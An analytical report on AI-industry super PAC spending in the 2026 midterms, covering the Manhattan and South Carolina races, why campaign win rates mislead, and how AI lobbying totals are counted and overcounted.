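That average combines two very different campaigns. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) puts outside spending at $777.4 million in the primaries and $3.2 billion in general election races with a declared winner. The AI networks accounted for a noticeable part of the primaries and almost none of the general election:

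| Spender | Amount | Share of outside spending |
|---|---|---|
| Both AI networks, primaries | $50.7 million | 6.5% |
| Both AI networks, general election | $7.9 million | 0.2% |
| Defend American Jobs (crypto), general election | $72.5 million | 2.3% |
| LCV Victory Fund (climate), general election | $44.5 million | 1.4% |
| Everytown for Gun Safety Victory Fund, general election | $34.7 million | 1.1% |

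Defend American Jobs, just one of Fairshake's committees, spent nine times as much on the general election as both AI networks together. The climate and gun groups each spent more than four times as much as the two networks, though few people called their issues central to the 2026 campaign. Without the New York primary, the AI networks' share of primary spending would have been under 4 percent.

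The largest party-aligned groups spent far more than the AI networks. MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, spent about $471 million, more than $170 million of it in the last three weeks, according to *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms* (Greenwood, 2026). Texas PAC spent $181.9 million on a single race, nearly three times what the AI networks spent on all their races.

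Many reports combine AI with crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) adds up spending by both industries' super PACs. Subtracting the AI networks' $63 million leaves at most $187 million for crypto, which is about three times as much and 5 percent of all outside spending. The crypto figure is an upper limit because White's total probably includes AI committees outside the two networks. AI groups also spent much less in their first election as major donors than crypto did in its 2024 push, which they used as a model and which totaled $245 million, according to Common Dreams.

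The combined figure for AI and crypto is misleading about strategy as well as size. White found that nearly three-quarters of the two industries' money went to competitive races, where most of it backed losing candidates. That pattern reflects crypto's spending, since the AI networks put very little money into close general election races.

Pro-Israel groups are a closer match in tactics. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobbying group, is known for spending heavily in primaries, and observers had expected AI groups to be its successor. Both have since become less open about their election spending. According to Sledge, AIPAC moved its spending "underground," while the AI networks cut theirs sharply after the primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) suggests that both were responding to public backlash.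 AIPAC kept spending on many races, and its candidates were still winning more often than not.

### Why the money went to safe seats

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of its $36.0 million attacking Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety law and who lost his House primary in June. It spread the other $27.9 million across 50 candidates it supported, an average of about $560,000 each. Public First spent $15.0 million of its $26.8 million supporting Bores.

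A few hundred thousand dollars can matter a great deal in a primary for an open seat, though it would make little difference in a close Senate race. Whoever wins the nomination in a safe district will almost certainly go to Congress. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising for the Republican Chris Gober in the Texas district where he was running, according to The Texas Tribune.

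The network also tended to support candidates who already agreed with it. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits." Sledge suggested that a few allies in Congress can be enough for an industry that mainly wants to stop regulation, because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one.

Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. By one set of race ratings, Leading the Future spent 31 percent of its general election money, or $2.3 million, on competitive races. It spent the same amount on one candidate, Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

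Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI. Similarly, in a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and a question like that tends to produce disapproval.

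The pullback has possible causes other than backlash. Primaries are cheaper than general elections, and a network that wants allies in both parties has good reason to stay out of the races that decide which party controls Congress. Backlash is a more convincing explanation for Leading the Future, which had $34 million and didn't spend it, than for Public First, whose super PACs had nearly run out of money.

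### Payments through Delaware companies

American Mission and Think Big paid most of their bills through two new companies registered in Delaware. By late October, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered buying ad time, making ads, consulting and other services.

In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint alleging that the companies are shells that hide whom the super PACs really pay (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Both companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.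 The FEC can't act on the complaint because it doesn't have enough commissioners for a quorum.

The arrangement hides the vendors but not the donors or the candidates, so the totals above still hold. If a well-known Democratic firm made Think Big's ads, for example, its other clients couldn't learn that from the filings. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, suggested that some vendors may not want the public to connect them with the AI networks.

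### Ads that left out AI

Most ads from the AI networks weren't about AI. Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that they often didn't mention it. Leading the Future funded one ad telling voters in Utah that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA," and another in Texas calling Gober a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also ran ads for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

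Other ads dealt with health care and immigration. One praised Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma," Wieder reported in the Los Angeles Times. In New York, Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Think Big told viewers that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," Wright reported for CNN. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir.

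AI did come up sometimes. An early ad against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," and the ad for Gober mentioned investing in technology to defeat China. But both networks largely avoided the subject, according to News Times (2026), which republished Wieder's story.

The subjects of these ads are better evidence about salience than the amount spent on them. The networks exist to influence AI policy and could have advertised on any subject, but their consultants evidently thought that Trump, immigration or drug companies would do more to win a primary than the candidate's position on AI. For example, Allred's campaign website had a chatbot that would explain his plans for AI, but the ad that Jobs and Democracy ran for him in Texas attacked Trump and didn't mention AI.

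Leading the Future had another reason to keep quiet about AI. Its position was unpopular, and a group with an unpopular position will avoid an issue that voters care about a lot. Its silence could therefore mean either that voters didn't care about AI or that they cared and disagreed with the group.

Public First's silence on AI is harder to explain that way, because its position was popular. When Anthropic made its first donation, it cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the standard model of issue voting, Public First's candidates were already close to most voters on AI, so mentioning it should have helped them if voters cared much about the issue. The group seems to have decided that voters didn't.

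There are some reasons not to read too much into that decision. Fairshake had also run ads about subjects other than crypto in 2024, so the AI networks may have copied its approach without testing it, and consultants can misjudge voters. Candidates also like allies to repeat their main themes, and most of these ads were for primaries, where loyalty to a party or to Trump matters more than it does in November.

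Candidates and their allies spent $173 million on ads about data centers in the general election alone, nearly three times what the AI networks spent in the whole cycle. Campaign strategists apparently believed that power bills and land use could win votes, while the people with the largest financial stake in AI regulation rarely campaigned on it.

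## Did AI money decide any races?

AI money came closest to deciding a race in Manhattan, where Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary in June 2026 by about 4,300 votes. The two main networks had spent more than $21 million for and against him, mostly for him. In November, most of the candidates AI groups helped in close races lost, but most of those candidates were Republicans, and 2026 was a bad year for the party.

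### The Manhattan primary

New York's 12th congressional district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to an NPR report that WYSU (2026) republished. Its representative, Jerry Nadler, first elected in 1992, was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's June 23 primary was almost certain to replace him.

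Bores, a member of the state Assembly and a former Palantir engineer, centered his campaign on AI regulation. He had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws, which requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. Before signing it in late 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

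The network announced in November 2025 that it would keep Bores out of Congress, and it spent about $8 million trying. Public First responded by spending about $15 million to support him, and Chris Larsen's super PAC added more. AI-linked groups spent $27 million in all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Total outside spending passed $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

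Three of the five ads in one commercial break during a June debate were about Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. In the first, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had funded to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class. The second ad mentioned AI as the source of the money against Bores, and it attacked the donors.

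His opponents also criticized him for the AI money supporting him. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, said in a debate that Bores was "in the pocket of big tech" because Anthropic had ties to Public First. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, argued that he could regulate AI better because no big AI company was backing him, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*.

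Lasher won with 39 percent to Bores's 35 percent. Schlossberg took 11 percent, and two other candidates had 7 and 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

### Did the attack work or backfire?

Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among the network's first victories in a competitive election. Late on election night, Lasher led Bores by 40,106 votes to 35,822, according to *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). On that count, Bores would have won if 2,143 of Lasher's voters, about 2 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. The $8 million of attack ads could plausibly have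 changed that many votes.

Several other factors could also have decided the race. Nadler, who had once employed Lasher, endorsed him in February, and so did Hochul at some point. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million promoting Lasher, who campaigned on housing and affordability and was the expected winner. The race was so close that losing any one of these advantages might have changed the result, so the attack ads could have been decisive without being more important than the other factors.

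Others argue that the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which favors stricter AI rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Piper (2026) made a similar case the day before the vote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, arguing that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI.

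Bores did rise in the polls, but the attack is only one possible reason. Leading the Future announced its campaign seven months before the primary, when few voters would have been following the race, and serious candidates usually gain support as voters learn who they are. The attack also brought in money on his side. AI groups spent more than $18 million supporting Bores, or over $500 for each vote he had on election night. It's plausible that the attack helped him by attracting donors whose ads won him votes, but the polls Calvin cited can't distinguish that from voters rallying to him because the AI industry opposed him.

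Leading the Future barely mentioned its win, and its election night statement left out Bores's name. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported, citing a person familiar with the network's strategy, that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like this one. Calvin took the silence as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the loss. It may also have had little to celebrate, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centers. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could reasonably argue that the network should have backed Bores.

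Brad Carson of Public First called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," and said the fight had "raised AI safety as a salient issue." Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." Before the vote, Carson had told NOTUS that even a narrow defeat would prove there was political support for regulating AI, but warned against reading too much into the result.

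Bores also thought the spending had raised AI's profile. He told the AP, in a story carried by Newsday, that the attack had united teachers, tech workers, AI safety advocates and progressive activists in opposition. In September he started a nonprofit, Who Decides, to help Democratic-leaning groups develop AI policies, and had already raised $10 million. He said seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary (Gioino, 2026, *‘Give the American people a say in how AI develops’*). Sixteen members of Congress also contacted him in a single week, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the primary doesn't explain all the interest.

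Those calls show that politicians were paying attention to AI, but not that voters were. The primary is a poor test of whether voters cared about AI because the two leading candidates agreed on much. A voter who cared only about AI safety laws could have been happy with either man, though one who wanted to stop data centers had a reason to prefer Lasher.

### South Carolina

Among candidates in competitive November races, the networks spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whom Trump had picked for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, and Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting her over the whole cycle (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). White gives about $4.1 million for her primary runoff and the general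 election.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent. Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Rouhandeh thought the industry gave her so much because it was desperate to keep its allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of its cause.

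An internal poll on October 5, about a month before the vote, had Andrews ahead of Graham by 3 points. Her campaign kept it private to avoid alerting national Republicans, according to Semafor's account in Political Wire's *How Democrat Annie Andrews Shocked the World* (2026). Andrews won by 4.4 points, and the 1.4-point difference is well within the error of most polls. Any effect of the money that arrived after early October was too small to detect by comparing these two numbers.

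Graham also ran about 10 points behind her own party's candidate for governor, according to *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026). The same people voted in both contests on the same day, so a bad national mood for Republicans can't explain that gap. Andrews's attacks over data centers may have contributed, but Graham was also an appointee who had never held the seat before, and Trump had rallied for her three times. The result doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

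### The other close races

White's list of competitive races, plus two that Sataua adds, includes 13 cases in which an AI group helped a candidate running in November. Some of the money went into the candidates' primaries. The Alliance for a Better Future, which appears four times, is a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks.

| Race | Candidate helped | AI group | Amount | November result |
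|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Graham (R) | American Mission, Building the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Lost |
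| Nebraska Senate | Ricketts (R) | Public First | $263,000 | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Montana 1st | Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
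| North Carolina 1st | Davis (D) | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000 | Won |

Only one of the ten Republicans won, and all three Democrats did, so guessing that the Democrat would win gets 12 of the 13 cases right without any information about AI money. In Florida, where the two networks took opposite sides, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate, the Republican, lost.

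Democrats won control of Congress and took Senate seats from Republicans in South Carolina, Iowa, Texas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and Kansas (Walker, 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews Will Take Over Lindsey Graham's South Carolina Senate Seat*). White's list shows AI money behind the Republican in four of those seven states and none in Texas, North Carolina or Ohio. Other big donors also lost. Elon Musk's candidate was defeated in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

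Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But two of the three Republicans Public First had helped in these races also lost. The industry's side was pessimistic even before the vote, and in October Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The Democratic wave makes the AI groups' record look worse than it was, but the wave may itself have been partly a reaction to AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. If so, subtracting the whole national swing would also remove some of AI's effect on the results. That effect would come from public opinion about data centers, though, not from the super PACs' spending.

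### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto network that the AI groups copied, had some expensive losses in 2026. Its spokesman nevertheless gave a newsletter a flattering statistic, that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the races are sorted by how close they were:

| Type of race | Won | Total | Win rate |
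|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was favored | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All races | 84 | 92 | 91% |

The favored candidates were likely to win without help, so the first row, which makes up four-fifths of the total, provides almost no evidence about whether the money worked. If Fairshake had sent small sums to 100 more safe candidates and they had all won, its record would have been 184 of 192, or 96 percent, even if its money had not changed a single result.

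The competitive races are more informative. If all 18 had been coin flips, Fairshake's side would have won about nine without any spending. It won ten, and one extra win could easily be luck. Nine is only a rough baseline, because White's competitive category also includes races that leaned toward one side. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

The 92 percent is also almost the same as the 91 percent that Fairshake claimed after 2024. In 2024 the network took credit for ending Sherrod Brown's Senate career in Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he won. The percentage barely changed despite these opposite results, so it can't be a good measure of the network's power.

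The AI networks' records have the same weakness. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two hadn't yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, according to CNBC. That is 25 of 26 decided races, or 96 percent. In the close November races in the table, the network won one of four. The combined record of 26 of 30, or 87 percent, hides how badly it did in those close races. Including the safe seats it backed in November would raise the figure further.

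Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Buckhout in her primary. She won it but lost the general election, so the same spending counts as a success in the primary record and a failure in the general-election record. Which count is fairer depends on whether the network wanted a friendly nominee or a friendly member of Congress.

Public First had backed candidates in 11 races by July, and only Bores had lost, a win rate of 91 percent. But about $15 million of the $20 million it had spent by then went to him, so only about 25 percent of its money went to winners. White's *Election results* shows a similar gap for crypto and AI money combined. The super PACs got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but only 72 percent of the money was on the winning side.

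The AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, AP). Crypto groups accounted for most of the failure, spending $12.8 million against two Democrats who won.

Scorecards can also make spending look less effective than it was. After the 2012 election, the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, calculated that only 1.29 percent of the more than $100 million spent by the Republican group American Crossroads had helped bring about the result it wanted, according to CJR. That doesn't prove the money was useless, because a group that spends heavily on close races in a bad year for its party will score very badly even if every ad gains votes.

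### What a causal test would need

Finding out whether money decided a race requires estimating what would have happened without it. Graham lost by 4.4 points. If she would have lost by 6 points without the AI money, it narrowed her loss by 1.6 points. If she would have lost by 3, the money, and the nickname it helped to justify, widened her loss by 1.4 points. A scorecard records a loss either way.

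A good test would compare races with similar partisan lean, candidates, incumbency and other spending, where an AI group spent money in some but not in others. Ideally, chance would decide which candidates got the money, but the groups choose them for reasons connected with the outcome. The money looks effective when they back likely winners and useless when they try to rescue an ally in trouble. Opponents also respond with their own spending, as they did for Bores, so even two otherwise matched districts might differ in AI spending on both sides.

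In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White called the spending "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway races, but it had no control group. Her tallies and Sataua's compare spending with results, which helps check the groups' boasts but can't show that the money caused the results. A researcher could get better evidence from existing records, for instance by comparing how far Republicans with and without AI money ran ahead of or behind the party's other candidates in the same district. The 10-point gap in South Carolina is a single observation of this kind, which isn't enough to show an effect.

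### An issue, or the donors' motive?

In most of these races, donors gave because of AI, but the candidates argued about other issues. Axios concluded in July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he wasn't convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

Some campaigns did talk about AI. Bores and Rutinel campaigned on regulating it. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit." The Republican the group supported lost his seat. In Manhattan, South Carolina and North Carolina, opponents used AI money against the candidate who received it, so the money can become an issue even when the ads it pays for don't mention AI.

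The spending may have been aimed more at politicians than at voters. Kovacevich thought Leading the Future was warning politicians that supporters of strict rules would face attacks, while Public First was promising them help. Such signals could affect legislation without changing any election results. Crypto's supporters can point to a precedent, since Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, after Fairshake's 2024 campaign.

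Leading the Future's warning doesn't seem to have frightened many people. On the day Bores lost, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race. He had refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and had attacked AI super PACs in his campaign, and he said he would keep working on AI policy. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had gone into the Manhattan primary "as a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians didn't seem to fear it afterward.

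## How much is spent on lobbying about AI?

Nobody knows how much organizations spend on lobbying about AI, because federal law doesn't require them to disclose it. The seven companies at the center of the debate together report spending about $23 million a quarter on lobbying on all subjects, which is less than 2 percent of federal lobbying spending. But the number of organizations that mention AI in their lobbying reports has more than tripled since 2022, and the industry has spent more on public campaigns than on lobbying Congress.

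### What a lobbying report contains

A quarterly lobbying report gives only one total, covering all issues. The form's instructions, on the Clerk of the House's *Page Two*, require filers to name the parts of a bill that interest them, not just the bill number.

The total is itself an estimate. Under the Clerk of the House's guidance, a company can calculate it from staff time or count the whole budget of its Washington office. The total must include the time of people who aren't lobbyists, such as a chief executive who meets an official. The GAO estimates that filers could document all their subject codes on 87 percent of reports.

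Adding lobbying reports together can count the same money twice. If a company spends $600,000 on its own lobbyists and $400,000 on an outside firm, it must report the full $1 million, and the firm separately reports its $400,000 in income. Adding up every report that names the company therefore gives $1.4 million. The same thing happens with trade associations, because a company must include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying, and the association reports that spending too.

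Other money never appears in lobbying disclosures. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate advises TurbineOne, an AI defense company, on its message, but it isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne and so doesn't disclose those fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### Why "AI lobbying" totals mislead

Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, spent $15.7 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In a recent description of its lobbying on the defense budget, the company listed AI alongside hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter, according to *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an OpenSecrets analysis republished by Truthout. A total for companies that lobbied on AI would include all $15.7 million, even though AI was only one of the subjects.

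Suppose that line was one of 20 on which Lockheed spent equal amounts, and that AI took up a quarter of it. AI's share would then be:

15.7 ÷ 20 ÷ 4 = about $0.2 million

On those assumptions, the usual total overstates Lockheed's AI lobbying by a factor of about eighty. The real figure could be several times higher or lower than $200,000, and it can't be determined from the filings.

The error grows when researchers add up whole industries. Health and finance organizations that mentioned AI in 2025 reported $503 million in lobbying, nearly a tenth of the federal total. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client," and much of the $503 million went to older subjects such as Medicare payments and banking rules.

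Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. This total overcounts AI lobbying because it includes the full fee for any report that mentions AI alongside other issues, and because the search terms included "internet of things" and "smart glasses." It also leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists, which is a large part of lobbying spending for a company like Meta.

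A later figure from the same organization doesn't fit the first series. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported $53 million in AI-related lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the "record" $37 million at the end of that year. Bloomberg Government probably widened its search in between, so at least part of the apparent jump from $37 million to $53 million in one quarter isn't real growth.

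### How many organizations lobby on AI

Counting organizations avoids the problem of dividing up the money. Public Citizen and OpenSecrets both search the written descriptions, but Public Citizen also looks for data centers and autonomous vehicles, which helps explain why its numbers are higher:

| Year | Public Citizen | OpenSecrets |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 304 | 158 |
| 2023 | 594 | 451 |
| 2024 | 821 | 648 |
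| 2025 | 1,024 | 774 |

There is no full count for 2026 yet because fourth-quarter reports aren't due until January 2027. Oprysko reported that early in 2026, more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time. Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, tracks how much a small set of large technology companies spend on lobbying and how many lobbyists they have.

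Tanglis and O'Grady's most quoted finding is that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists, 3,570 people, worked on AI in 2025. This is weak evidence of how much of their time AI took, because an organization that mentions AI once counts the same as one that lobbies on nothing else. The total would make AI the fourth most lobbied subject in Washington, behind the federal budget, taxes and health, and ahead of defense and energy. But Tanglis and O'Grady warn that the comparison isn't like for like, since the other subjects are official codes and AI is a phrase that lobbyists write under them.

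Lobbying on trade grew faster than lobbying on AI that year because of Trump's tariffs. Filings on trade rose by 42 percent, while the number of AI lobbyists rose by 15 percent and the number of clients by 25 percent, according to Bloomberg Government. One lobbyist said in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* that chief executives had begun calling their Washington offices about trade themselves.

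Most of the lobbying on AI comes from outside the software industry. Software and services companies accounted for 30 percent of the AI lobbyists that corporations hired in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most of any client, with 91. The drug industry's trade association had 30, and Walmart and the chipmaker Nvidia had 28 each. Some of these clients want limits on AI companies. The music industry, for example, wants stronger copyright protection, and ASCAP, which represents songwriters and publishers, spent more on outside lobbyists in 2025 than Apple or Anthropic did.

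Other companies lobby to sell their products to the government. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, raised its lobbying spending from $550,000 to $910,000 in a year as it sought money in the defense budget for autonomous systems. This kind of lobbying has little to do with what voters think about AI.

### What the biggest companies spend

These are the latest quarterly totals published for each of the seven companies, with third-quarter 2025 figures for comparison. They cover everything each company lobbied on.

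| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Latest figure | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million | Third, 2026 |
| Google | $3.6 million | $5.3 million | Second, 2026 |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.4 million | First, 2026 |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | about $3 million | Second, 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $1.97 million | Second, 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million | Second, 2026 |
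| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.2 million | Second, 2026 |

The 2025 figures are from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), except OpenAI's, which is from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Meta's latest total is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Amazon's is from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The rest are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*. Google files through several subsidiaries, so part of its increase may come from the sources counting different ones.

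Meta's lobbying spending hardly changed over a year in which data centers went from a local complaint to a campaign issue. The company has many other reasons to lobby, including online safety, privacy, taxes and content moderation. Anthropic nearly doubled its spending over a shorter period. Its whole business is AI, so its total is probably the closest of the seven to measuring AI lobbying alone.

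Spending by the AI specialists appears to have risen again before the election. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That would put their spending in the previous quarter at about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which already include the firms' fees. Spending probably rose either way. If it rose by 22 percent from Issue One's total, the three companies spent about $5.4 million from July to September.

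### Compared with other industries

The latest figures in the table add up to about $23 million. Total federal lobbying in 2025 was about $5.3 billion, or $1.3 billion a quarter, so the seven companies account for:

23 ÷ 1,325 = 1.7 percent

These companies' share of total lobbying spending happens to equal the two AI super PAC networks' share of outside spending on congressional races. It is an upper limit on the share of the total that they spent on AI lobbying, since it includes their lobbying on other issues, but it leaves out the hundreds of other organizations that mention AI.

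The drug and health products industry spent roughly $380 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than any other industry, and oil and gas companies spent roughly $150 million, according to OpenSecrets. Eleven large technology companies together spent more than $105 million in 2025, according to Sludge (2026). Even if two-thirds of that had gone to lobbying about AI, which is unlikely, they would have spent less than half as much on AI as oil and gas companies spent on all issues.

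Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which specialize in AI, spent about $5.8 million between them in the first half of 2026. That is a pace of less than $12 million a year, compared with about $25 million for the crypto industry in 2023.

Groups that want stricter rules spend much less on lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady found that corporations and their trade groups hired 82 percent of AI lobbyists in 2025. Universities, unions and advocacy organizations were among those that hired the rest. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which works on bias and surveillance among many other subjects, spent $1.8 million on lobbying that year, while Microsoft spent about $10 million.

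### Public campaigns and the states

Lobbying totals can leave out the cost of airtime for ads aimed at the public, an important omission for AI. Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action is about twenty times its record lobbying quarter. On the other side, Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law in November 2025, several times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying all year. These campaigns are probably a better guide than lobbying reports to how much the companies care about AI policy, although nonprofits don't have to report their spending as they go.

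Companies also lobby state governments, but each state has its own disclosure law, and nobody has published a national total for state lobbying on AI. Some federal figures include state lobbying, because a company may choose to report under the tax code's definition, which covers lobbying state officials and appeals to the public. The Clerk's guidance forbids the company to subtract those costs. Two companies with the same federal total may therefore have spent quite different amounts lobbying Congress.

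### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption is a good test of what the lobbying achieved, because many of the companies wanted it and Congress voted on it. It was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the Republicans' tax and spending bill, which contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate was using a procedure that allows a bill to pass with a simple majority but only covers provisions that affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have had to refrain from regulating AI to get federal broadband money.

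Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions but abandoned the deal a day later. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

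The defeat was less complete than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to strike the ban once it was clear that he had lost, and most senators had no reason to go on record for a losing position that their own governor opposed. The vote might have been close if Blackburn had kept to the compromise. It does show that the companies could not hold a Senate majority for a provision that had already passed the House.

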